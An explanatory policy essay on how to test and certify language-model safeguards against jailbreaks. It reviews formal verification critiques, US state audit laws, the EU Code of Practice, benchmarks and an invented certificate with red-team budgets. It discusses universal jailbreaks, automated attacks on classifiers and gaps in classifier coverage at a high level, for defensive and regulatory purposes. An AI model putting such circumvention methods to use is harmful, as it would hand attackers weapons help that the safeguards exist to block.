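*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, names two critiques as the most substantial. The first, Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it. Developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat models directly. In the second, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and doubts that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative".

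Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this by arguing that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. The first reply is fair, although making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. The second is weaker for misuse, because a person can do serious harm with a chatbot's help even if nobody can predict the result accurately.

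Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. On this view, the difficulty of verifying today's chatbots matters less, because developers could eventually replace them with systems designed this way. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce and to help with specifications. For example, AI could find cases where two drafts of a specification give different answers, though people would still have to decide which answer was right.

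Until then, the proposal is most convincing for narrow devices, such as its example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is far easier to specify than harmful advice. The restriction would also work whichever chatbot an attacker had used and however many accounts they had spread their questions over. It would still miss a pathogen that nobody had put on the list, and an attacker could look for a machine without the restriction.

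## What laws and outside auditors require

Lawmakers have largely avoided having to specify harmful behaviour by making each developer write its own safety rules. Illinois will also make the largest developers hire an outside auditor to check that they follow those rules. But no law in Illinois, California or New York requires an independent body to certify that a model's safeguards withstand attack, and neither does the European Union's code for AI developers.

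### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

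From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before a release, and uses outsiders to assess how well the safeguards work. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the Act that contains these rules. The law firm Akerman describes the aim as determining whether developers follow their own stated protocols, so an auditor can hold the safeguards only to the standard the company has set for itself.

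Companies have a reason to keep their safety promises vague, because auditors check them against their own frameworks. Suppose one company promises that ten outside specialists will each attack every new model for 100 hours, and that it won't release the model if any of them finds a universal jailbreak. A second company promises only to "review the adequacy of safeguards using appropriate tests". If both find a universal jailbreak and release their models anyway, the auditor has to report that the first company broke its framework, but may well conclude that the second complied. The frameworks are public, though, so critics can point out which ones commit to very little.

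An auditor could go further under a provision in the same section of the Act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. For example, if a company announced that nobody had broken its safeguards while its own red team had a working universal jailbreak, the auditor could report a violation without deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

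A compliance audit can also find failures that attack tests miss. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for some contractor traffic for 11 months, which red-teamers attacking the public service would never have noticed. An auditor could have found the lapse by comparing the company's logs with a promise to run the classifiers on all traffic. Without an audit, the Act probably wouldn't expose such a lapse. It requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but these are mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, and they don't include the discovery of a new universal jailbreak.

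### Which harms the audit covers

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight.

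The cyberattack clause therefore would not seem to cover someone who used a jailbroken model to write an exploit and then directed the attack personally. The dispute that led the US government to put export controls on Claude Fable 5 was about this kind of help. An Illinois auditor may have no reason to examine the safeguards against it unless the company chooses to cover it in its framework.

On another point, the definition is stricter than the severity scale that Anthropic drafted after that dispute. The Act excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). So a company can't excuse its chatbot's weapons advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice, whereas under Anthropic's scale a competitor's weak safeguards can lower a jailbreak's rating.

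### Who may audit, and what they can see

Auditors need "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or hired people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also describe its methods, list everyone who took part and disclose any conflicts of interest.

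The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act contains no licensing system. It also doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a firm that earns most of its money from red-teaming a developer's models could audit that developer. Even without such a conflict, an auditor that wants to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

There may also be few auditors to choose from. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. Accounting firms know how to check records against rules, but most don't know how to break a classifier. Red-teaming firms know how to break one, but most don't know how to check records against rules. A joint team could do both, and firms have until the requirement starts in 2028 to form one.

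The Act gives auditors all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. This works for checking documents, but the Act doesn't mention access to the model itself, or to a version without safeguards, which a red team would need to measure what the safeguards add. An auditor could argue that such access is necessary, but the argument would be stronger if the company had promised specific test results in its framework.

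The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It has to keep the full report, but the Act entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency only to a redacted version. If the redactions remove the details of the tests, the officials who enforce the law may know little more than the public.

Under the Illinois Act, a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act does not give the state power to stop a release.

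### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires almost the same framework as the Illinois Act. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

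An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the bill's supporters dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York doesn't require audits either (Cooley, 2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to describe their safeguards "in detail". It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office might be able to ask developers for the results of their red-teaming and the hours spent on it, which would make their claims much easier to compare. But the office's rule-making power concerns reporting and publication, and the Act sets no minimum strength for safeguards.

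### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring evidence that safeguards resist attack. Developers can choose to follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how the safeguards meet this requirement and what their limitations are. The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards, as FAR.AI has urged developers to do. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see some of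 what the graders saw.

"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The criteria must include a safety margin for the possibility that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. A weak justification is easier to challenge than a missing one, and the AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security laws require them.

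The Code gives outside evaluators a larger role than the American laws do. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, independent evaluators have to assess a model before release unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. After release, the developer has to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties let the company block publication indefinitely.

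| Rules | What the developer has to show about resistance to attack | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How it approaches safeguards and outside assessment; no required test | No auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, in detail; no required test | No auditor, but a state office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California; no required test | An independent auditor, for compliance only |
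| EU Code of Practice | That safeguards are sufficiently robust against jailbreaks, with reasons and test results | The AI Office, usually with a report from outside evaluators |

The Code depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to judge technical arguments. The experts who led drafting of the chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and changing how it recruits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls.

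### Voluntary tests and standards

In Britain and the United States, the strongest outside tests of safeguards are still voluntary. UK AISI and CAISI have found serious flaws before and after releases, but they report these flaws to the developer and don't issue a pass or a fail.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has also drafted guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. The guidance recommends that developers predict how people could misuse a model, measure the risk, and make sure they can manage it before release. It also recommends that red teams test whether attackers could get around the safeguards. The guidance is voluntary and sets no passing score, but companies can cite it in their frameworks, and an Illinois auditor could then check whether they followed it.

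MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has built a jailbreak benchmark. It measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and reports the difference as the "resilience gap". If a model responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 75% of jailbroken ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5 points but is less safe in both tests, so a buyer needs to see the scores as well as the gap.

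MLCommons links the benchmark to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies can be certified under that standard, and a benchmark score could serve as evidence that they measure risks. But the certificate only confirms that a company has procedures for finding and handling problems. A company with good procedures can still sell a model that an expert could quickly jailbreak.

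### What a certificate could state

A useful certificate for safeguards would have to state exactly what the testers attacked and how hard they tried. This invented example is for an assistant that the public can use.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 4.2, as released on 3 March 2027, at all reasoning settings |
| Safeguard version | Input and output classifier 7.1 at its published blocking threshold; account-ban rules 12 |
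| Routes covered | Public chat and the paid programming interface; vetted customers excluded |
| Threat model | A novice working alone who needs many answers to make a known biological weapon |
| Attacker budget | 12 professional red-teamers working separately for 100 hours each, with any AI tools on public sale |
| Failure criterion | A jailbreak that gets usable answers to at least 15 of 20 secret questions |
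| Result | No failure; in a trial run, 10 of the 12 testers found a flaw that the certifier had planted |
| Dates | Tests ended on 1 March 2027; certificate expires on 1 September 2027 |
| Withdrawal | A replaced model or classifier; a qualifying jailbreak unrepaired after 48 hours; classifiers off on any covered route for more than an hour |

The planted flaw is a positive control. Under the threat model, the certificate doesn't cover a trained biologist who needs a single answer, or anyone planning a cyberattack.

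If each tester counts as one independent trial, 1,200 hours of failed attacks still leave a 95% upper bound of 22% on a similar person's chance of success within 100 hours. To lower that bound to 1%, the certifier would need 299 testers and almost 30,000 hours. At $200 an hour, the cost would rise from $240,000 to about $6 million. A large developer could afford that, but finding 299 skilled people who work independently would be much harder.

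A certifier could ask for less evidence from the red team if other layers limited the harm from a jailbreak. It would then need to see the whole safety argument, perhaps in the form of AISI's example safety case, and the certificate would be a short public statement of the conclusion. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is easier to apply, but passing it can't replace this kind of certificate because the test uses only attacks fixed in advance.

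### Why a new classifier can void the certificate

Suppose the company replaces classifier 7.1 with version 7.2 in April, to block fewer harmless questions. It replays every prompt the red-teamers sent, and the new version blocks all the dangerous ones. That is reassuring, but nobody has yet tried to break version 7.2, which customers now use. The red-teamers wrote their prompts in response to what version 7.1 did. They gave up on approaches that 7.1 blocked early, and 7.2 may let some of those through if a tester develops them further.

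Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards a few weeks after FAR.AI's July 2026 result for the model. If that result had been a certificate, it should have lapsed when the safeguards changed.

If a company adds a second classifier, keeps version 7.1 running unchanged and blocks whatever either one flags, the system still blocks everything it blocked before. The old test result should mostly still apply, provided that blocked requests don't go to a fallback model the certifier never tested. A certificate could therefore allow additions without a full retest but require one when the company removes, replaces or loosens a safeguard.

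Even this rule would be impractical for the developer in AISI's example, who retrains the assistant and its classifiers every day. A certificate tied to one version would last only a day. The certifier could instead approve the retraining procedure, require a red team to continually attack the current version, and limit how much that version's test results may worsen. This gives less assurance about any particular day's classifier, but forbidding updates would be worse because the company couldn't fix a jailbreak without losing its certificate.

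Certificates also go out of date even when the company changes nothing, because attack methods improve. A good certificate would list advances in attack methods, such as the automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, as reasons to retest.

The EU Code already includes part of this idea. Developers have to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. They generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the justification, the developer has to complete the new assessment before the change reaches the public. The Code doesn't make clear whether replacing a separate classifier counts as a change to the model. If that doesn't count, the developer only has to update the report within a reasonable time, and people could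 meanwhile be using the model with safeguards that nobody had reassessed.

### Whether certification should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory certification is that voluntary testing can miss the companies that need it most. Careful testing at Anthropic doesn't stop an attacker who switches to Grok, and a company with weak safeguards has little reason to invite a test it expects to fail. Publishing frameworks helps only if someone can tell a good one from a bad one. Akerman compares a law that requires only transparency to "buyer beware", but most of the people a biological weapon would harm are not the AI company's customers.

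Opponents can argue that the tests aren't good enough to be legal requirements. UK AISI thought in 2024 that independent tests couldn't yet certify a system as safe, and the 22% bound shows that even an expensive clean result rules out little. A legal pass mark might also encourage developers to prepare specifically for the test and give customers false confidence.

These objections are strong against a certificate that declares a model "safe", but much weaker against one that states which attackers failed, how long they tried and on what date. Developers already publish such claims, and requiring an independent body to check them would add information even if the tests remained imperfect. A government could start by requiring that models be tested and the results published, then decide on a pass mark once it had results from several companies.

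Such a law would need competent testers. Two federal legislators, one from each party, have written a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the draft, the government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to carry out audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, tells officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effects it would have.

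Licensing would fix one weakness of the Illinois law, because an auditor that approved poor work could lose its licence. The regulator could also test applicants directly by planting flaws in a practice system and counting how many they found. But strict entry requirements could leave very few auditors in a field that Bramwell says doesn't yet exist, and loose ones would give weak auditors an official endorsement. Developers could also still choose the most lenient licensed firm. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the auditors and paying them from fees charged to developers. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its Act, so the payments wouldn't be hard to arrange.

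The most contested government power is blocking a release. Fines of $1 million to $3 million are small for these companies, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. But a government can misjudge a jailbreak or use the power against a company it dislikes, and suspending a model also takes it away from people who use it for defence. Anthropic supports such a power if the government uses it through a transparent legal process.

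The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government can already force a model off the market. A law could limit this power by tying it to agreed conditions, such as a qualifying jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed by the deadline on its certificate. The government would still need an emergency procedure for dangers that those conditions don't cover. That procedure could require officials to show their evidence to an independent reviewer within a few days and to restore access if the reviewer found the evidence inadequate.
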